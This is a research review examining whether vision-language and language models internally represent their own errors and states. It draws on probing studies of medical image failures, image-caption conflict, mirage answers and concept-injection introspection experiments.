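Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, detected none of the 432 cases that radiologists had outlined on the images. Their explanations were fluent, and in one example Qwen described the clear space that a collapsed lung leaves beside the chest wall, then said it was absent. But linear probes on the last layer separated these cases from healthy ones with AUROCs of 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT.

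The signal was weaker than in two models that did detect the condition, where probes reached 0.851 and 0.891. The probes may also rely partly on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In another dataset, where Kale and Bajwa could restrict the test to 92 cases without a visible drain, the AUROCs for the two failing models fell to 0.421 and 0.411, below chance. They regard the outlined images as the decisive test because a radiologist confirmed each collapse, but those images could also show drains.

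Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models represent the finding but suppress it at the output. Their figures for the other dataset, ChestX-ray14, suggest a simpler explanation. The last column below gives the AUROC of the model's preference for "yes" over "no".

| Model | Cases detected | Last-layer probe | Model's own yes-or-no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67.1% | 0.786 | 0.841 |
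| MedGemma-4B | 37.7% | 0.819 | 0.795 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.613 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.545 | 0.586 |

In both failing models, the output score separates sick from healthy lungs at least as well as the probe does, so the weak information in the last layer reaches the output. But "no" always scores higher than "yes". The models fail because the signal is poor and the threshold is badly placed. More information may be lost on the outlined images, where the probes did better.

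Qwen's answers on ChestX-ray14 had an average probability of 97.6%, although only half were right. Lingshu, built from the same base model, had a lower average probability (84.1%) and was right more often (76.7%). Qwen's answer probability therefore doesn't indicate that its evidence is weak. Qwen could still have a separate monitor that doesn't affect this probability, but Kale and Bajwa didn't look for one. They also acknowledge that their probes show only that the finding can be decoded, not that the models use it.

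Yoshida and colleagues found a similar gap with simple diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL 8B named the colour of a given shape correctly 95.5% of the time, but the direction of an arrow only 53.9% of the time (chance is 50%). Probes still decoded the direction above chance.

However, the researchers reported each layer's accuracy at the best position in the image. Choosing the best of many positions inflates accuracy, just as choosing the best layer does, so 50% is too low a baseline. Probes on the words of the question provide better evidence, since for most properties their accuracy rose sharply at the words that named the relevant shape or arrow.

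To test whether the model uses these signals, Yoshida and colleagues replaced activations with an average vector wherever a probe did better than chance. At the encoder's layer 27, this lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more on shape and 32.9 points more on arrow colour than replacing the same number of random positions. The replacement removes everything encoded at those positions, so it shows that the model needs the positions, but not that it needs the particular signal the probe found. The method couldn't test arrow direction because the model's accuracy was already close to chance. Strengthening the decoded direction and checking whether the answers improve would be a better test.

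### Correct facts, wrong combination

The card puzzles of Dai and colleagues have no familiar answer that could compete with the image. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly from single cards, but when shown eight cards, it chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time. A small Qwen model answered every question about individual cards correctly in 362 full grids, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of them, so showing the cards separately doesn't explain the failures.

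Gemma succeeded only 33.5% of the time even when it received the same facts as text, so vision isn't the main obstacle either. The model reads the facts in response to one prompt and chooses the cards in response to another, so its correct readings don't show that it had all the facts available when it chose. This limits what the result shows about a mismatch between layers.

One test in the study bears on monitoring. When the model was shown eight cards as images, probes for whether it was about to answer correctly did little better than chance. They should have done better if the model had a clear internal signal that it was about to fail. But Dai and colleagues probed the last position of the prompt, before the answer. Gemma's confidence in trivia answers seems to form just after the answer, so probing there would be a fairer test for this kind of monitor.

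### When the image and caption disagree

A state that encodes a conflict would be a more direct candidate for a self-monitoring representation. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four models to report what either the image or the caption showed. Some models favoured one source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the pictured object when asked about the caption.

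After the early layers, probes could decode both the pictured object and the object in the caption, so these errors don't come from failing to encode one of them. The researchers then trained another linear probe to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. In every model, its accuracy rose through the layers and approached 100% near the end. It peaked later than the probes for the individual objects.

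A linear probe can separate matching from mismatched pairs only if an earlier layer has combined the image and caption information, or if the probe can recognise particular combinations. If the activations were just the sum of an image vector and a caption vector, the probe's score would be the sum of an image part and a caption part. The two matching pairs, dog with "dog" and cat with "cat", would then have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, so both matching pairs couldn't score above the threshold while both mismatched pairs scored below it. This benchmark has 20 kinds of object and thus 400 combinations, so success on combinations absent from the probe's training would be the strongest evidence of a general signal.

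Even a general signal may not be a monitor, because whether a caption fits a picture is a fact about the input, and a model can represent it without representing its own states. In the last layers, the probe may also detect competition between possible answers, in which case it would be measuring something close to ordinary answer probability. When the image and caption agree, both support the same word, so the model should be more certain of its answer.

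Hua and colleagues say their result doesn't show that a model uses the conflict information appropriately. InstructBLIP gives further reason for doubt, since it often reported the wrong source even though the conflict was almost perfectly decodable.

The researchers did find components that affect which source prevails. In Qwen2.5-VL, they multiplied the output of one attention head at a time by 10. Attention heads are units within a layer that move information between positions.

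| Head | Accuracy when asked about the image | Accuracy when asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| "Router" head (layer 11) | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image head (layer 19) | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption head (layer 13) | 73.5% | 96.3% |

The image and caption heads each favour one source regardless of the question. The router head favours whichever source the question is about. Strengthening it also raised accuracy on questions about the image from 34.5% to 44.5% on a harder dataset. A tenfold increase is far outside a head's normal range, so these effects show what the heads can do more than how much they contribute in ordinary use.

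The router head could be part of a monitoring system if it responded to the conflict signal. Hua and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and following the question's instructions could by itself explain what the head does. The conflict is also most decodable in the last layers, too late to affect a head at layer 11 while the model computes the same token, though a weaker signal may be present earlier. An experimenter could test the connection by switching on the conflict direction for a matching pair and checking whether the router head becomes more active.

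### Answers given as if from an image

Models can also answer some questions about an image without receiving it. Zhou and colleagues found that three models answered 34% to 38% of questions across 12 benchmarks correctly from the text alone, and 55% to 68% with the image.

Zhou and colleagues also blurred each image in seven steps. Between 29% and 48% of answers stayed the same throughout, depending on the model. On RePOPE, which asks whether a certain object is in a picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct. They treat unchanged answers as evidence that a model is insensitive to the lost detail, but grant that an answer may still be justified if enough of the image survives. On yes-or-no questions, a model could also base its answers on the clear image and then default to "no" as the blur increases. Its original "no" answers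 would then never change and would remain about as accurate as before, even though the model had used the image to reach them.

An experimenter who wants to know whether an answer came from the image therefore needs evidence from inside the model. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained four kinds of probe to tell mirage-like responses, which the model also gives without the image, from non-mirage-like ones:

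- A linear probe on one layer.
- A probe with a hidden layer.
- A linear probe on all layers joined together.
- A linear probe on the model's activations with the image minus its activations without it, for the same question.

The table shows the probes' accuracy after training on the residual stream with contrastive pairs, each made of two differently worded questions about the same image. The fourth probe doesn't compare the two questions in a pair. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the words of the response.

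| Model and benchmark | Linear | Hidden layer | All layers | With minus without image | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology questions | 75.0% | 72.2% | 67.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, college subjects | 65.0% | 62.6% | 58.2% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical exams | 68.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, radiology questions | 72.0% | 72.4% | 67.4% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
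| Qwen3-32B, college subjects | 57.8% | 59.6% | 53.4% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, medical exams | 57.2% | 57.4% | 50.6% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

The difference probe stands out, but its input and labels both come from comparing runs with and without the image. The label depends on how the response changes between the runs, and the probe receives the change in activations. For a mirage-like response, the model produces nearly the same words in both runs. For a non-mirage-like response, it refuses when the image is removed. If the activations without the image include that refusal, the probe may do little more than detect it. A classifier given both responses as text could reach 100%, because Ben-Levi and colleagues computed the labels from those responses.

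The overlap probably explains much of the high accuracy, but it can't make the task trivial, since the difference probe reached only 71% and 76% on the medical exams. An experimenter could find out how much the overlap explains by training a probe only on the activations recorded without the image. If that probe did as well as the difference probe, we would learn little from the high scores about how the model produced its answer when the image was present.

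The ordinary linear probe gives a fairer comparison because it uses only the run with the image. It beat a classifier trained on the words of the response in all six cases, by 1 to 13 points. But the wording of the question could still reveal the label. A question that mentions "this X-ray" may be more likely to make a model point out that the X-ray is missing than one that only asks about pneumonia. The linear probe could detect this difference in wording from the activations. A classifier trained on the questions would control for this, but one trained on the responses wouldn't.

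Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder or the projection under any probing method. For the contrastive pairs, this follows from the design, because both members of a pair have the same image and a standard encoder doesn't receive the question. Its activations are therefore identical for the two, and no probe could separate them. The null result is consistent with any difference arising in the language model, where the image and question are combined, but it doesn't show that the encoder represents the image equally well in both cases.

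The researchers suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it constructs false visual content and answers as though it had seen it. They base this on differences between benchmarks. Mirages were easiest to decode on the radiology questions, which give few clues in the text, and the wording of those questions lowered the smaller model's probability of the correct answer on average. The researchers have not tested this hypothesis by intervention.

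The second kind would be the closest parallel to a failure of human reality monitoring, because the model would be treating a signal it had generated as one from an image. An experimenter could test for that signal by training a probe for pneumonia on real X-rays and applying it to runs without an image. If the model has constructed an image of pneumonia, the probe should detect it, and its response should be weaker when the model answers from text alone. A positive result would establish only that a false image exists, whereas a monitor would also have to encode where the image came from.

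### Testing for a record of the override

None of these results meets the standard for a monitor. The conflict signal that Hua and colleagues decoded comes closest to the standard for decodability, but it may describe only the input, and nobody has shown that the model uses it. Ben-Levi and colleagues' linear probe predicts the source of an answer, which is a more suitable target, but its labels are a proxy and its accuracy is modest. The other studies mostly decode first-order content that the model's answer does not reflect.

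The caption head in Qwen2.5-VL allows a stricter test. An experimenter could show the model a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", ask what is in the image, and gradually strengthen the head until the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". The runs just before and just after the change have the same input and almost the same intervention, but the model's answer matches the caption only in the second. A later state that differs sharply between the two runs may be a record of the override.

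The state might just encode the word "cat". To rule this out, the experimenter should repeat the test with a picture of a cat and the caption "A photo of a dog", so that the override produces "dog" instead. If the same state again marks the runs in which the model followed the caption, the experimenter could activate it in an ordinary run and ask the model whether its answer came from the image or the caption. A model that uses the state as a monitor should become more likely to say "the caption", even if its answer about the animal stays the same.

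## Can language models detect changes made to their own activations?

In concept injection, experimenters insert a state into a language model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The prompt is the same with or without the inserted state, so the model can't infer the answer from the prompt, unlike in most studies of confidence.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method with Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. It has four steps:

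1. Build a vector for a concept. Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words in the same prompt.
2. Steer the model with this vector, *v*, at one layer while it processes a new prompt, after multiplying *v* by a chosen strength.
3. Ask the model. The new prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
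4. Score the answer, usually with another language model as the judge.

Suppose there are only two activations. If the "bread" prompt gives (3, 1) and the average is (1, 2), then *v* is (2, −1). Injecting *v* at a strength of 2 adds (4, −2), which changes a state of (0, 5) to (4, 3).

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) score detection of an injected concept separately from its identification. The detection rate is the share of runs with an injection in which the model claims to notice something, and the false-positive rate is the share of runs without an injection in which it does so. To measure identification alone, they start the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, then check which concept the model names.

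### Why naming the concept is weak evidence

Adding a "bread" vector to a model's activations makes the model more likely to say "bread". If someone then asks the model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about", as it would without the vector, and complete the sentence with "bread". The answer is correct, but the model can produce it without representing its own state.

The bread vector has no obvious connection to the claim that somebody injected a thought. To make that claim in injected runs and deny it in ordinary ones, the model needs a process that responds to whether its state fits the rest of the context. Macar and colleagues therefore concentrate on detection. They cite Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who worry that an intervention may produce an accurate report without passing through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett call this "causal bypassing"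 and consider detection the strongest existing test against it.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, must depend causally on that state, and must not rely on the model reading its own earlier output. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words. This last criterion amounts to requiring a monitoring representation, and Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for one.

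### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a detection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. The 20% therefore measures detection and identification together.

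The production models made no false claims in 100 ordinary trials. Their actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%.

The model failed in most trials. At low injection strengths, it often detected nothing. Sometimes it denied any injection even though the concept appeared in its answer, as in "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, it wrote about the concept instead of answering the question, or produced garbled text.

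The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the successes. Random vectors had no effect until their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 out of 100. Concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 and 4. Reversed concept vectors were about as effective as the originals at strength 4, although the words the model named in response to them followed no pattern.

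The wording of the question also affects the results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of ordinary trials and 42% of injected ones, but only 2 of its 50 answers in injected trials suggested awareness of the injected concept. Telling the model about injection seems to help it connect a disturbance to the right answer.

### Telling thoughts from text

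An injected vector might make a model behave as though it had read the word "bread". To test this, Lindsey gave the models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept over its tokens. He then asked them either what word they thought about while reading or to repeat the sentence. All the models did both correctly at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

The injection therefore didn't overwrite the text, and the model reported either the text or the injected concept depending on which it was asked for. This falls short of reality monitoring, because the model never had to judge where the concept came from. It could also have answered the question about its "thoughts" by saying whatever word the vector promotes. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising, since middle layers already represent ideas that are more abstract than the words in the text.

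His other experiment tested whether models can tell when someone else has written their reply. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But when he injected the bread vector over the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

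Injecting a different concept controlled for general disruption. Injecting the bread vector after the forced reply didn't have a similar effect, so the timing matters too. The natural interpretation is that the model checks the word against a stored intention, much as Wu and Xiao's agents seemed to check an echo against the message they had chosen.

But the injection may also have changed how the model interpreted the sentence. If the sentence now seems related to bread, a model that simply judges whether the word fits will accept it without referring to an earlier intention. The model could still copy the sentence exactly, but copying doesn't require the right associations with the words. The most effective layer was just over halfway through the network, earlier than in the other experiments, so Lindsey concludes that these abilities rely on different mechanisms.

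### A signal that fades before the output

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector stayed on while Claude wrote its answer, but in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed it before asking the question. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but only while it processed the opening exchange. Any detection had to rely on information the model had stored from those earlier tokens.

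With a plain prompt that described the method accurately, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer's earlier states can affect its later ones, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The average accuracy across the two kinds of trial was then (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70%, where chance is 50%.

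They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word that layer favours. Under injection, a preference for "yes" appeared at about layer 48, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found the same pattern in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in ordinary runs. Injection lowered those odds on simple questions with the answer "no", so it wasn't just pushing the middle layers toward "yes" in general.

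It is hard to explain the prompt's effect solely by the accurate information it contains. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got their best accuracy, 84%, by asking whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" and adding filler text. They acknowledge that the model could answer this question from the concept's ordinary effects, without detecting an intervention. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. A low detection rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has no signal, and what the question asks may account for a high rate.

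### How the model overrides its default "no"

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into its activations. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4. The model detected about 39% of the injections, with no false positives.

Attention contributed little to detection. The most important component was the part of layer 45 that processes each position separately. When the researchers replaced its output with the average from ordinary runs, the detection rate fell from 39.0% to 24.2%.

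To examine such components, they used transcoders, networks that re-express a component's computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "No" and called them gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the vector.

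Hundreds of thousands of earlier features reduce the gates' activity. Each becomes more active as an injection grows in one particular direction. Together, they can make a gate respond to injections in opposite directions, even though each feature responds to only one. For example, suppose an injection has strength *x*, one feature has activity max(0, *x*), and another has activity max(0, −*x*). If the gate's activity is 3 minus their sum, it is 3 without an injection and 1 when *x* is +2 or −2.

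Resetting the gates in injected runs to their ordinary values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model falsely report one up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the influence of all the earlier evidence features roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Features that promoted "Yes" had no comparable effect, so detection seems to work by suppressing a default "No".

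This circuit comes closer to a monitor than anything else in the research on language models. The model's internal state can vary while the text stays fixed, the model's report depends on the gates, and the experimenter can make the report wrong by changing them. But the gates normally seem to produce negative answers to questions, and many of the earlier features represent particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite. The circuit could therefore produce a "yes" in response to a disturbance without any single state that represents "my processing is unusual". The evidence of the disturbance may exist only as the combined effect of many weak features.

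### The effect of training stage

A base model, which has only learned to continue text, goes through further training to become an assistant. Lindsey found that base versions of Claude often claimed to detect thoughts in ordinary runs and did no better overall than chance. Macar and colleagues compared different versions of Gemma 3 27B:

| Version | Injection strength | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
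|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Up to 4 | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The refusal direction is a direction in activation space that makes the model decline requests. Removing it raised the rate of correctly detected changes much more than the rate of false claims of a change, which suggests that training a model to refuse requests, or to deny having thoughts, also suppresses accurate reports.

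The researchers used OLMo 3.1 32B to find which kind of training matters, because its developers have published a version from each training stage. Supervised finetuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

| Training | Difference (percentage points) |
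|---|---|
| Published version after supervised finetuning | −11.5 |
| Published version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Further DPO on the finetuned version | +14.4 |
| Further training on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| Further DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

The ability seems to come from the contrast between better and worse answers, since imitating the better answers alone doesn't produce it. Removing any one domain from the preference data still left the difference at 8 points or more, so no single domain was necessary.

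Some of the improvement could come from a stricter threshold for claiming detection. Suppose the model's tendency to say "yes" averages 0 both with and without an injection, but its standard deviation is 2 with an injection and 1 without. With a threshold of 0.2, the model would say "yes" in 46% of injected runs and 42% of ordinary ones. With a threshold of 3, it would say "yes" in about 7% of injected runs and 0.1% of ordinary ones. The stricter model would appear to have learned to detect injections, although only the threshold changed. A stricter threshold probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the gates' response to injection is also much weaker in the base model, so the internal processing differs too.

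Further training can improve detection considerably. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, always added at one layer, to make Gemma report injections. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false positives. They argue that the vector mostly amplifies an existing ability, since it left the layers involved largely unchanged. They also cite a study by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, whose finetuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections. But finetuning on the task may create a new detector, so such results are weaker evidence of what the original model could do.

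### Does the vector simply promote "yes"?

The model might say "yes" only because the injected vector makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Macar and colleagues report that Victor Godet found similar shifts toward "yes" in a Mistral model for the detection question and for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Godet also found above-chance detection in a task that didn't require a "yes" or "no" answer, so a general bias toward "yes" can't explain every result.

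Macar and colleagues tested a more specific version of the objection, that concepts are detectable only if their vectors point partly along one direction. They found the direction that best separated the average detected concept from the average undetected one, and split every concept vector into its component along that direction and the remainder. They then swapped one part at a time between detected and undetected concepts.

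For concepts that the model usually detected, swapping the component along the direction lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the remainder lowered it to 44.4%. For concepts it rarely detected, the same swaps raised detection from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%, respectively. The effect of swapping the remainder suggests that detection does not depend on a single direction alone.

They also tested opposite vectors. For 23.3% of pairs of detectable concepts, the model detected both the vector made by subtracting one concept from the other and its opposite, compared with 3.2% for pairs of undetectable concepts. A single direction *y* that promotes "yes" would not explain both detections. Injecting *v* would change the score for "yes" in proportion to *y*·*v*, and injecting −*v* would change it by the same amount in the opposite direction, so at most one of them could make "yes" more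 likely.

These tests rule out a single linear push as the full explanation, but not a nonlinear bias that depends on the question. Lederman and Mahowald found clear signs of such a bias. At many layers, Qwen's outputs reported an injection into another model as often as an injection into Qwen itself. They interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of their paper, but later judged that analysis incomplete.

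Even at layers where Qwen reported its own injections more often than another model's, it gave strange answers. At one setting, it claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real detection question was higher than for any of these, so some sensitivity remains after subtracting the bias, though less than the raw detection rate suggests.

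Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Factual questions with obvious answers are therefore too weak a control, because the model may be too certain of the answers for any disturbance to change them.

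A better task doesn't let the model succeed by saying "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses fixed text and asks the model to choose among ten position labels or "none", so a bias toward "yes" can't pick out the right position. The paper also reports that Hahami and colleagues found a general shift toward "yes" in simple detection questions, but that detection still worked in harder versions with ten sentences. However, an injection could make one position stand out, and the model could then choose that position without representing its own state.

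### Detecting something unusual without knowing its source

A model could notice that its state is unusual without representing why. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal information that isn't available from the input, and the report must come from a representation of the model's own representations. They grant that concept injection meets the first condition.

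The main experiment adds a "gaslight" condition. The experimenters tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but they don't change its activations. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often labelled these gaslight trials as injections.

This result is ambiguous by itself because the prompt does change the model's internal state, and a person told to obsess over bread might reasonably say that someone else put the thought there. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed with three answers, although it largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two.

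These models showed no sign of using a representation of source, which a monitor like the one in Lau's theory would supply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a similar result. Their Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said they had finetuned its weights as when the prompt correctly said they had changed its activations, so the model apparently couldn't tell which they had done.

Singh and colleagues don't treat source monitoring as the test of a second-order process. A monitor could represent a state's content but not its origin, and a simple mechanism could recognise the signature of an injection without representing anything about the model. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. Its reports would be accurate, but it would only react to a number. Length alone doesn't explain the actual findings,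 since random vectors of equal or greater length had little effect, but a more complicated rule might.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, detection counts if the model's report depends on the internal change, doesn't go through the model's outputs, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. This is right for a broad notion of introspection, but it leaves open whether the model has a state that represents another state or only a chain of features that responds to disturbances.

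### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an injection without identifying its content. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of them and correctly named 1% to 14%, while Llama detected 4% to 32% and correctly named 1% to 13%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in runs without one, but there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-positive rates of up to about 10% and 6% remain possible. The detection rates also exclude incoherent answers, which were common at some layers and strengths.

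When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, and its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should instead have been related to that concept, such as "flour" for "bread".

Three further experiments support the separation of detection from naming:

- Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the injected word, such as "Bread", before asking the question. At one layer of Qwen, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%.
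- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but from layer 50 on, Qwen mentioned the injected concept less often.
- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The late correct guesses suggest that continued steering eventually pushes the model to say the concept, after it has claimed detection. Macar and colleagues' circuit fits this account, since resetting the gates lowered correct naming under their fixed opening only from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than in detection.

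Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen 32B a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read the most likely number from its late layers. Under the best prompt, these answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). They were almost always correct for "programming", but never for "cats" or "bread". A tendency to say the injected word can't explain these results, because the answer was a number and the vector was no longer active.

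In this model, prompts that improved identification also tended to improve detection (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlation was not significant in two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald object that the information may persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The information was also greatest under a prompt where detection was no better than chance, which suggests that the content can be available when the model chooses a number without contributing to whether it reports an injection.

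A monitor that can detect that a state is unusual, but not what it represents, is more like Fleming's one-dimensional monitor than Brown's, which repeats the content of the state it represents. But Fleming's monitor distinguishes "present" from "absent" in perception, and none of these experiments shows that the injection signal does this when the model processes ordinary input.

### States that no input produces

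Injecting a strong bread signal into an unrelated conversation creates a combination that ordinary text may never produce. Grant and colleagues raise the same concern in their work on interventions outside a network's natural range, and the garbled answers at high strengths show that injections can push a model well beyond normal operation.

The circuit probably did not develop specifically to detect injections, since ordinary preference training produced it. Some of its evidence features respond to interjections and informal transitions in text, so the circuit may reuse features that handle surprise in language. Macar and colleagues also describe a possible mechanism that Lederman and Mahowald considered, in which the vector makes the model predict text about bread and the actual prompt does not match that prediction. The model would be detecting this mismatch, which is useful for predicting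 text anyway. Macar and colleagues say that Lederman and Mahowald's evidence supports this mechanism for some of the behaviour but not all of it.

The experiment on forced replies is closer to ordinary use because Claude disowned the words even without an injection. Users of such models can write part of a reply themselves, so distinguishing those words from the model's own is useful in practice. But as the alternative explanation of that experiment shows, a model can often do this by judging whether a word fits the context.

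To learn whether the results of injection experiments apply to natural monitoring, researchers would need to find runs in which an ordinary internal signal is unusually strong or out of place, then check whether the same evidence features and gates respond. If the gates respond only to injected vectors, they can't help the model correct errors it makes on its own.

### Which representations a model can put into words

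A model's report can cover only information in a form that it can turn into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens to find such information, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

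*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. Applying the model's output step to *J*_ℓ*h*_ℓ gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because a direction may lead to a word in one text without generally being available for speech. Each word also has its own direction in the residual stream. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states that combine a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

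To test whether these directions control reports, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "soccer". They swapped the values of the soccer and rugby components in the activations, and the model answered "rugby". If the first two coordinates stood for soccer and rugby, the swap would turn (5, 1, 2) into (1, 5, 2) without changing the rest.

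The lens is defined by effects on later words, so some influence on reports is built in. In the more informative test, the researchers split whole concept vectors, made in much the same way as Lindsey's, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. After both parts were scaled to the same size, swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

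The results were similar when the researchers injected each part and asked the model to report a thought. The part inside the J-space was nearly as effective as the pure word directions, while the part outside it produced few reports even at several times the strength. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their ordinary values removed nearly all of the remaining effect. A model therefore can't use most of what it represents about a concept to name it, so its failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state is absent. But the lens only gives directions for concepts that are single tokens, and may miss others that the model could describe in several words.

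These experiments test which concept the model names, so they explain how it identifies a concept better than how it detects a change to its activations. A model can name a concept without representing that it is thinking about that concept.

Some of the lens's readouts might be representations of the second kind. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "orange", but at some layers it also showed "thoughts", "imagine" and "thinking". The instruction could have produced these words without any monitoring. When a model failed to suppress a thought it was told to avoid, the lens sometimes showed "damn". If "damn" depends on the failure itself, then under the same instruction it should appear when an experimenter strengthens the forbidden thought and disappear when the experimenter removes it.

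## Where does the comparison with brain experiments hold, and where does it fail?

Research on monitoring in artificial networks has taken many of its methods from neuroscience, including probes, lesions and confidence ratings. Whether a method supports the same conclusions in artificial networks depends on what made it informative in brains.

### Tests that carry over

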